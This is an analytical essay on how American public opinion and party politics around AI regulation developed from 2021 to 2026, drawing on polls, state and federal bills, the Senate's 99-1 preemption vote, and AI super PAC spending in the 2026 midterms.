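In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied the early, cooperative years. They surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, several months before ChatGPT made AI familiar to the public. They also examined the hearings, speeches and votes on four laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022.

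In the survey, 65% of legislators wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. Social and ethical risks were a major concern for 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. The parties disagreed more about how to regulate AI and about particular uses of it. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight, and only 38% favored formal government regulation, compared with 67% of Democrats. Among Democrats, 51% thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans.

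Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators who received the questionnaire responded (about 2%), and they were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. About 43 were Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap between the parties of less than about 18 points could be due to chance. The survey is therefore better evidence of the parties' large disagreements than of their apparent agreement.

Jacobson and colleagues used the four laws to identify "partisan triggers", the features of a proposal that can start a party fight. One is how supporters define the problem. Idaho's 2019 bill dealt with software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters first warned that the software could be racially biased, and opponents replied that this was speculative or untrue. The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then emphasised secrecy, arguing that nobody could tell how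 much weight the software gave to each factor. Legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and unanimously passed a bill that opened the software to public inspection.

The choice of policy tool can also divide the parties. In 2019, both parties in Illinois supported a bill that required employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to review their video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state if they relied only on AI to choose people for in-person interviews. The amendment carried no penalties, but some Republicans called it a burden on small businesses, and a few voted against it.

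Who takes part in the debate also matters. When Colorado considered a bill in 2021 on insurers' use of AI, ten insurance associations testified against it or asked for major changes, while 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. The next year, six academics testified for a bill to restrict facial recognition, and its only two opponents were from the security technology industry. Several Republicans who had spoken against the insurance bill voted for this one. Businesses do not always push Republicans away from regulation. Idaho's bail companies, which could lose customers if judges used software to release more defendants without bail, helped to write the state's bill.

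The last trigger is the policy area in which a proposal ends up. Political scientists call the legislators, officials, lobbyists and experts who regularly deal with one area, such as policing or insurance, a "policy subsystem". A new technology can fit into several areas, so its regulators have some choice about where to place it. Jacobson and colleagues use the term *subsystem shopping* for picking the area where a proposal will meet the least resistance. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which helped keep it from becoming another argument about crime. In Idaho, a civil liberties lawyer's group described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions. Some Idaho legislators who had opposed a bill became interested in it once it seemed to be about government technology in general.

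The cases can't show how much each trigger mattered, because several changed at once. The Illinois amendment introduced a tougher tool and also made race the main subject. Colorado's two bills differed in their witnesses, their policy areas and whether they restricted private companies or public bodies. The cases also include only bills that became law, which leaves out any that party conflict killed.

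Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the agreement was superficial. Republicans could accept a consent rule because it required little of businesses, and Democrats could accept it as a first step towards stronger rules.

Local politicians from the two parties initially moved closer together on regulating AI as it became better known. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after ChatGPT's release. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, narrowing the gap from 32 points to 16. In both years the parties differed more over policy than over what they expected AI to do.

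### Public concern changes sides

Every year since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the share in each party who were more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew counts independents with the party they lean towards. A negative gap means this share was higher among Republicans.

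| More concerned than excited about AI | Republicans | Democrats | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | –14 |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | –14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | –13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | –9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | +1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | +7 |

Between 2022 and 2023, concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, so the gap between the parties hardly changed. Over the next three years, concern fell by 10 points among Republicans and rose by 10 among Democrats. These changes offset each other, so national concern was 52% in both 2023 and 2026.

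The share of Republicans who were more excited than concerned about AI barely changed, from 9% in 2023 to 10% in 2026. Most of the shift in Republicans' answers was to the middle option, which rose from 31% to 40%.

Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans account for most of the change. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but did not change significantly among people nearer the centre of each party. Strong partisans tend to follow politics closely, so this is roughly what Zaller's model predicts when party leaders disagree. As with climate change, though, some of the shift may come from people switching parties rather than changing their views on AI.

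The gap between the parties on jobs also reversed, almost entirely because Democrats' views changed. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. By 2026, 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats expected this.

In late September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast in the United States, according to a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The 22-point gap is three times as wide as Pew's in June, but the polls asked different questions, so this does not mean that the parties moved apart that much over the summer. Someone can be as excited as concerned about AI in daily life and still think that companies are rushing. The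 AP-NORC question was also closer to a current political dispute. Leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, while Trump argued that slowing down would give China an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

### Shared goals and different fears

The same AP-NORC poll found little difference between the parties on keeping AI under human control. About eight in ten adults considered such control an extremely or very important priority for the government, and almost as many said the same of protecting workers. The parties also gave similar priority to promoting innovation. Environmental harm mattered more to Democrats, while economic growth and competition with countries such as China mattered more to Republicans.

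Human control is easy to agree on because no party leader argues against it, so voters have no cue to oppose it. The question also includes a goal but no law, agency or cost. Similarly, 96% of the state legislators surveyed by Jacobson and colleagues supported the "careful management" of AI, but the legislators split over formal regulation. Unlike human control, environmental protection and competition with China already divide the parties on other subjects.

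The gap between the parties stayed small in a poll that made people choose between goals, which suggests that they don't agree only because pollsters let them call every goal important. *Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters online in mid-September and found that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans prioritised safety over innovation. With only a few hundred people from each party, the 7-point difference could be due to chance.

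The parties disagree more about which harms are likely. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults. Majorities in both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. On economic inequality, which Democrats have long emphasised, 66% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans saw a high risk.

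Human extinction, the most extreme catastrophic AI risk, came between these. A third of adults saw a high risk of it; the share was 40% among Democrats and 24% among Republicans. Campaigners who warn about loss of control can therefore count on wide agreement that humans should stay in charge, but Republicans are less likely than Democrats to see disaster as a serious possibility.

### Support for rules, confidence in regulators and votes

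The table shows different gaps between the parties on concern about a danger, support for a rule and confidence in the regulator. The figure on speed comes from AP-NORC, the choice between safety and innovation from *Trump and AI*, and the question about confidence from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The other figures come from the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll.

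| Share who agreed in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| There is a high risk of human extinction from AI | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Safety should come before innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| The federal government does too little to regulate AI | 80% | 54% | 26 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 74% | 61% | 13 |
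| Opposed to a new data centre in their community | 81% | 58% | 23 |

Majorities of both parties want more AI regulation in national and state polling. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) surveyed 1,000 likely voters in Georgia and found that 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. The 21-point gap is large, but a politician who proposes a rule can cite majority support in both parties.

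People who want more regulation do not necessarily trust the government to do it well. Between 2024 and February 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share among Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. A Democrat who distrusts the regulator may want a stronger law, different officials or an independent body, so the rise is weak evidence that Democrats have turned against regulation.

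AI also has little influence on how people vote. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan as saying that, after the November 2026 midterms, only 1% of voters named AI as what had driven their vote. But when his firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. In September, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had reported that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI. These answers are compatible, because a voter can prefer such candidates and still choose whom to vote for based on prices or immigration.

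Neither party clearly owns the issue. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small lead on handling AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant lead. Two polls that let people reject both parties help to explain why the lead is so unstable. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more and 21% trusted Republicans more, but 39% trusted neither. In October, the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll put Democrats ahead by 26% to 19%, with 49% trusting neither. Only about half of the people in each party told AP-NORC that their own side would handle AI better.

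### Cues from the White House

Trump has given voters most of the prominent Republican cues about AI. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that set standards for AI safety and security. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal it, and Trump did so on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next month, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The administration later dropped "safety" from the name of the government's AI Safety Institute.

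In December 2025 Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold federal funds from them, although the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a similar restriction on states. In the opinion article *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) criticize the order and argue that it made the political sides clearer.

By September 2026, some of the industry's leaders wanted to slow down. Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and called warnings about AI a "hoax". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would police themselves. By signing it, he accepted that companies needed controls, but he consistently opposed binding rules.

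The timing of these cues only partly matches Pew's figures. Republican concern fell by 4 points between 2023 and 2024, while Biden was still president, then by 5 the next year and 1 the year after. Democratic concern did not change in the first of those years, then rose by 5 points in each of the next two. If Republicans were simply following Trump, the order against state laws should have reassured them, but their concern barely moved in the year that included it. The rise in Democratic concern over the same period resembles the reaction that Merkley and Stecula described for climate change, with the parties reversed, although Democrats may also have been listening to their own candidates. Six annual polls are too few to tell these explanations apart.

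Many Republicans have not adopted Trump's position, and some may not know what it is. *Trump and AI* found that 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy, and another 42% were unsure about it. Asked whether Trump put innovation or safety first, 42% of Republicans chose innovation, 28% chose safety and 30% did not know. Trump had both mocked warnings and signed an accord, which made his position harder to recognise. Some elected Republicans also openly disagreed with him.

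In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 80% of Republicans who identified with Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement approved of how he was handling AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. MAGA Republicans may have adopted his view of AI, but they also tend to approve of whatever he does, so the difference does not show that he persuaded them. Even after his remarks in September, 54% of all Republicans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

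### Data centres

AI companies need very large data centres, and people who live near proposed sites have objected to the noise and the demand for water and electricity. Mills reports that the side that opposed development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in the November elections. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls in which large majorities of voters opposed building a data centre in their community.

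Trump strongly supported data centres, but his influence on Republicans had limits. Among MAGA Republicans, 53% favoured building more data centres nationally, while 58% of all Republicans opposed one in their own community. Abstract arguments about competition with China may be less persuasive to people who expect higher electricity bills.

*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August survey that asked 1,000 Americans to explain their views. Local data centres were opposed by 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans. Environmental damage was the most common objection, given by 28% of respondents, while 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry. The environmental objection could help explain why Democratic concern about AI rose, but it cannot explain why Republican concern fell, since most Republicans opposed data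 centres too.

The researchers also found that opponents of data centres preferred Democratic House candidates by 48% to 25%, and that some of this link remained after they allowed for party, ideology and personal characteristics. They suggest that the issue helped Democrats to win, but people who had already decided to vote Democratic could also have taken up one of the party's campaign themes. If only 1% of voters put AI first, data centres probably decided few votes outside the places where developers wanted to build them, although the firm's question about AI may have missed some people who were angry about a data centre.

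### Companies and their executives

Some voters may be reacting to the people who run AI companies. At an event Mills describes, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily linked anxiety about AI to a long-standing distrust of technology companies, especially social media platforms. He added that AI executives' warnings about job losses had made people more anxious. But general distrust would make both parties more worried, whereas Republicans became less worried.

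Distrust of particular companies fits the reversal better. The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of America's most visible companies. In 2024, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the gap was 12 points (Axios, 2026). Party differences also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. An executive's politics had already affected the reputations of Elon Musk's companies. Tesla fell from 8th in the ranking in 2021 to 95th in 2025, after Musk had become a prominent Trump ally, and Republicans thought better of his companies than Democrats did (Axios, 2025).

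Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a partisan gap of only 1 point in 2026. Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products after it refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans (Washington Times, 2026). This suggests that people were partly judging companies by their relations with Trump. However, Anthropic was new to the ranking in 2026, so it has no earlier score for comparison. The gap may also have been small because people who knew little about the company had no partisan reason to like or dislike it.

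The parties' experience with AI at work does not explain the reversal well. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found that 30.1% of Democratic workers and 25% of Republican workers used AI frequently in early 2026. The difference was no longer significant after they controlled for education, and Republicans used AI slightly more than Democrats in the same kinds of jobs. Views about losing a job to AI did not differ measurably by party through 2025, but a 4.2-point gap had appeared by early 2026. People's occupations change too slowly to explain such a sudden gap, so political messages are a more likely cause.

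### Trust in whoever governs

People may also worry less about a technology when their own party is in charge of it. Under Biden, Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats and had less confidence in the government to regulate it, but both gaps reversed under Trump. Confidence changed even more than concern did. In Pew's surveys, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to doubt the government in 2024, and Democrats were 13 points more likely in 2026, a swing of 29 points.

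Democrats' answers about Europe support this explanation. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that in March 2025, 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% trusted the European Union to do so. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and 33% trusted the European Union. Democrats evidently still had faith in regulation itself but had lost faith in the people who would carry it out at home.

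Opinions of companies also changed, so trust in the government does not explain everything. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026 the figures were 53% and 65%. Control of the companies had not changed with the presidency, but several of their leaders had become visibly close to Trump, and Democrats may have expected his administration to leave the companies unsupervised.

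Trust in the government and party cues together explain why the two parties moved in opposite directions better than data centres or a general dislike of technology companies do. These two explanations are hard to separate while one president is the source of both, but a change of president would help. If people mainly worry when the other party governs, Republicans should become more concerned about AI again under a Democratic president. If voters have instead learned that worrying about AI is a Democratic position, the gap between the parties should persist, as the gap over climate change has.

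## AI risk: attempts to keep both parties involved

Several politicians and campaigners have tried to stop concern about AI from becoming a purely Democratic position. They have sponsored bills in cross-party pairs, collected signatures from people who rarely agree, and set up campaign committees for each party. Their clearest success was a Senate vote in July 2025 that left existing state AI laws in place.

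### How a ban on state AI laws lost by 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House passed a Republican budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. This was a form of *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the measure as the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also supported it. According to the Daily Herald, supporters argued that a patchwork of state and local laws was slowing the industry and weakening American companies against Chinese ones.

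Opponents of the ban included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Republicans who broke with their party said the ban would endanger jobs, infringe on states' rights and let deepfakes spread (The Markup, 2025). Democrats such as Senator Maria Cantwell defended state consumer protection laws, including those against robocalls (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*).

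Conservative activists gave Republican voters their own reason to object to the measure. On Steve Bannon's podcast, the lawyer Mike Davis called it an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists" and asked viewers to phone their senators. Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* reports that Davis said he had texted President Trump and advised him to stay neutral. Trump never took a specific public position on the ban (Axios, 2025), so Republican senators could oppose it without openly defying him.

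Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was the decisive senator. Her state has many musicians, who worry about AI imitations of their voices. She first agreed a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, that cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws, such as those on child sexual abuse material and the unauthorised use of a person's likeness (Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*). Advocacy groups then said a loophole in the compromise would remove Tennessee's protections for children and artists (Axios, 2025). Blackburn withdrew from the deal, arguing that Congress should pass its own online safety and privacy laws before blocking state laws (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). She and Cantwell proposed an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate passed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis, a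 Republican, voting against it.

The 99 votes against the ban on state AI regulation exaggerate how much the senators agreed. Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them could defeat the ban by joining all the Democrats. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes one person as saying that everyone had realised "the votes weren't there". By then, senators who had wanted the ban, including Cruz, had nothing to gain from voting for an unpopular measure that was going to fail. The vote is good evidence that a few Republicans objected strongly, but not that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

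Catastrophic risk also played little part in the public argument. Someone worried about chatbots and children could vote the same way as someone worried about states' rights, because both wanted to keep existing laws. To support a new safety rule together, they would have had to agree on what it should require. By November 2025 Republicans in Congress were trying again to block state laws (Quinlan, 2025, in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), and Trump issued his order against those laws the following month.

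### Bills with a sponsor from each party

Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, have worked together on AI longer than most senators. In 2023 they held hearings together and published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop advanced models. They also proposed a bill that would let people harmed by generative AI sue the companies, which would not have the legal immunity that websites have for their users' posts. When Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill without a recorded vote, Ted Cruz objected.

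Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 came closest to addressing catastrophic risk. It would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to submit them for Department of Energy testing before release, and fine those who refused at least $1 million a day. The tests would check for dangers such as loss of human control. A month later the two senators introduced a narrower bill to keep AI companions away from minors. Congress still had no comprehensive AI law in December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

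Cross-party sponsorship did produce one federal law on a narrower harm. Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar sponsored the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Melania Trump campaigned for it, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. Unlike the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, it dealt with a harm whose victims were easy to identify, and it had the president's support.

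In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan tried to trade federal safety rules for limits on state laws. Their June 2026 draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). That month, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only the largest models. It would stop states from adding their own requirements for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but leave other state rules in place, including those that protect minors.

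The partnership came under strain after Democrats won the House. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws survive, an arrangement known as floor preemption. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not accepted the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. But that month two Democrats and a Republican also launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, with more than two dozen members. Like the Conservative Climate Caucus, the new caucus may leave individual Republicans less exposed politically.

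The parties agreed more on computer chips. House leaders of both parties supported using the annual defence bill to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, although Trump's administration had agreed in December 2025 to allow some of those sales. Framing the sales as a security issue gave Republicans a familiar reason to limit the business of an AI company, Nvidia. But export limits do not require American developers to make their models safer.

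### Republican states and a Republican White House

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who had worked at Google, proposed one of the few AI safety bills from a Republican. It applied to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those earning at least $500 million a year had the heaviest duties and would have had to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Companies with popular chatbots that children might use would also have needed a child protection plan, and the bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

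A Utah House committee unanimously approved an AI bill. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill died in the Senate. Other objections may have contributed, but the earlier unanimous vote suggests that the letter mattered.

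After the White House opposed his AI bill, Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican state senator in a June primary and won by 69.5% to 30.5%. Bob Inglis had lost his primary by a similar margin after accepting climate science. Local matters may have decided Fiefia's race, so it does not prove that Utah Republicans want AI rules, but it shows that a Republican could oppose the president on AI and still win a primary. Fiefia told a panel in December that he would bring the bill back.

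In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis proposed AI rules in December 2025, including protections for children who use chatbots, and argued that a president could not cancel states' powers by executive order. The state Senate passed a version in 2026, but the House did not. Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the election to succeed him in November, may also support state regulation. The industry's largest campaign group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Donalds, who then supported state rules that the group's funders opposed (NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*).

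### From Steve Bannon to Susan Rice

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a short statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all mental tasks. It called for a ban on developing such systems until scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, but also Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

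The mix of signatories lets readers with different politics find someone they trust, and makes it harder to dismiss the demand as one party's project. But Bannon had attacked technology companies for years, so his signature was not very surprising. Neither he nor Rice held office, so they didn't have to vote on a law or defend its cost.

The institute also published a survey of 2,000 American adults from the same autumn, in which 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure includes both people who want a delay and people who want a permanent ban. It also comes from a campaign group that asked about a subject few respondents had considered, so it is better evidence of a general preference for caution than of a settled demand.

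Religious leaders outside both parties' leadership have addressed AI. Pope Leo XIV, the first American pope, told cardinals in May 2025 that he chose his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution, and that AI now posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the superintelligence statement. In spring 2025, two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to Trump supporting powerful AI tools but opposing smarter-than-human machines that nobody could control. Moore had advised Trump before, which made him a more likely messenger to the White House than a Democratic senator.

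Appeals to human dignity, like poll questions about keeping AI under human control, specify no regulator or penalty, so it is difficult to trace any vote to them. In May 2026 Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters made a more specific request in an open letter, asking Trump to test and approve powerful models before their release. The letter showed that part of his movement wanted government control, but Fortune (2026) reported that Trump abandoned a planned executive order on AI that week after technology billionaires urged him to.

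### Two campaign networks, each with an arm for both parties

AI companies and investors also funded *super PACs* to influence the November 2026 elections. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light national regulation that overrides state laws. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead Public First, which launched a few months later and wants stronger safeguards.

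Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit group linked to Public First, on condition that the money not be spent on elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself. The table combines Sledge's account with figures from NDTV Profit and Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Public First's total is self-reported.

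| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife | Anthropic; Dario Amodei |
| Democratic committee | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican committee | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
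| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

A separate tracker puts all AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races at $79 million. It may leave out state races and other costs that the groups include in their own totals.

The networks fought hardest over the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher rebuked the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat (Rogelberg, 2026). Some of the advertisements against Bores attacked his earlier job at the data company Palantir rather than his AI law.

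Leading the Future lost support because of its victory. Many OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again.

Its biggest gamble in the general election was South Carolina's Senate seat, in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Two Republican House candidates, in Montana and North Carolina, also lost after American Mission spent more than $500,000 on each.

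Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, Democrats who had written major state AI laws. It also backed Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican with a bill on nuclear-related AI risks. The Democrats it backed did better overall, and several of the Republicans lost (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*).

### What a won race can show

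Both networks claimed success, but the number of winners is weak evidence of their influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and eight who each have a 30% chance. The group should expect about 41 winners out of 48 even if its money has no effect. Leading the Future's actual record was almost identical, and it spent mostly on safe seats in the general election. By late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge.

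A super PAC's choice of races can make its record look much better. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, claimed a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates had won all 74 contests in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

National conditions make even the close races hard to interpret. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in an election dominated by the cost of living and the war in Iran, and a president's party usually loses seats at midterms (The Straits Times' *US midterms*). Most Republicans in the closest races lost, whether the industry network or the safety network had backed them. If opinions about AI had decided these races, the safety network's Republicans should have done clearly better than the industry network's.

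Voters did care about AI. In an exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice (Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*). In another survey, only 1% had named AI as the issue that drove their vote. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, so it does not show how many people were thinking about loss of control and how many about electricity bills.

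A campaign can also win a race without advancing its position on the issue. Defeating Bores replaced one supporter of AI safety with another. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after his election. The networks may have more influence on politicians who don't want to be the next target, but the November results probably weakened that threat. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members of Congress to fear angry voters more than the industry's money.

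### The case against the safety campaigns

Critics say the safety movement looks broader than it is. Much of the research and advocacy on catastrophic risk has relied on a few donors, above all Coefficient Giving, a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency gift worth hundreds of millions of dollars from Vitalik Buterin alone. The critics argue that the famous names on a statement can hide how few people decide what the campaigns ask for. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win regulations that suited it.

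This criticism is fair of Public First, whose best-known backer sells AI and would have to follow the rules it promotes. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) says the side seeking tougher rules has its own transparency problem. The criticism explains less about the 99–1 vote, since attorneys general, governors and Bannon's audience had their own reasons to oppose the ban. The industry's network also depended on a handful of rich donors, and either side's funding is a reason to check its arguments but doesn't settle whether they are right.

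A second objection is that rules entrench large firms. A company with hundreds of lawyers can handle audits and 50 sets of state requirements, while a start-up may have to leave some states. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued at the December panel that inconsistent rules would burden small businesses most. His group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It also estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group assumed rather than measured (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

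Supporters of frontier safety bills reply that the bills exempt small firms. Few start-ups could afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in both Fiefia's bill and the FRONTIER Act. The reply is convincing for those two bills but not for every state AI law, since some cover ordinary businesses that use AI to make decisions about people. A fixed computing threshold will also cover more companies as computing gets cheaper.

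The third argument is that regulation would help China. If American companies must wait for approval or defend themselves in dozens of states, Chinese companies may build stronger systems first, and their government could use them for military or political advantage. Safety advocates reply that publishing a safety plan takes little time compared with training a model, and that limits on chip exports slow Chinese developers more directly. This reply is stronger for disclosure rules than for a ban on superintelligence, because a ban would require China to stop too.

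Whether or not the China argument is right, Republican strategists doubt that it wins votes. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), the lobbyist Greta Joynes said that "beat China" had not resonated where it needed to.

### Results under pressure from the president

The parties have cooperated more successfully to block AI legislation than to pass it. The 2025 coalition preserved the states' power to regulate, and by December 2026 Congress had not passed a general override of state laws, despite Trump's order and a White House proposal for a national standard. But the cross-party bills on catastrophic risk had not become law either. Democratic-controlled legislatures in California and New York passed the best-known state laws on catastrophic risk.

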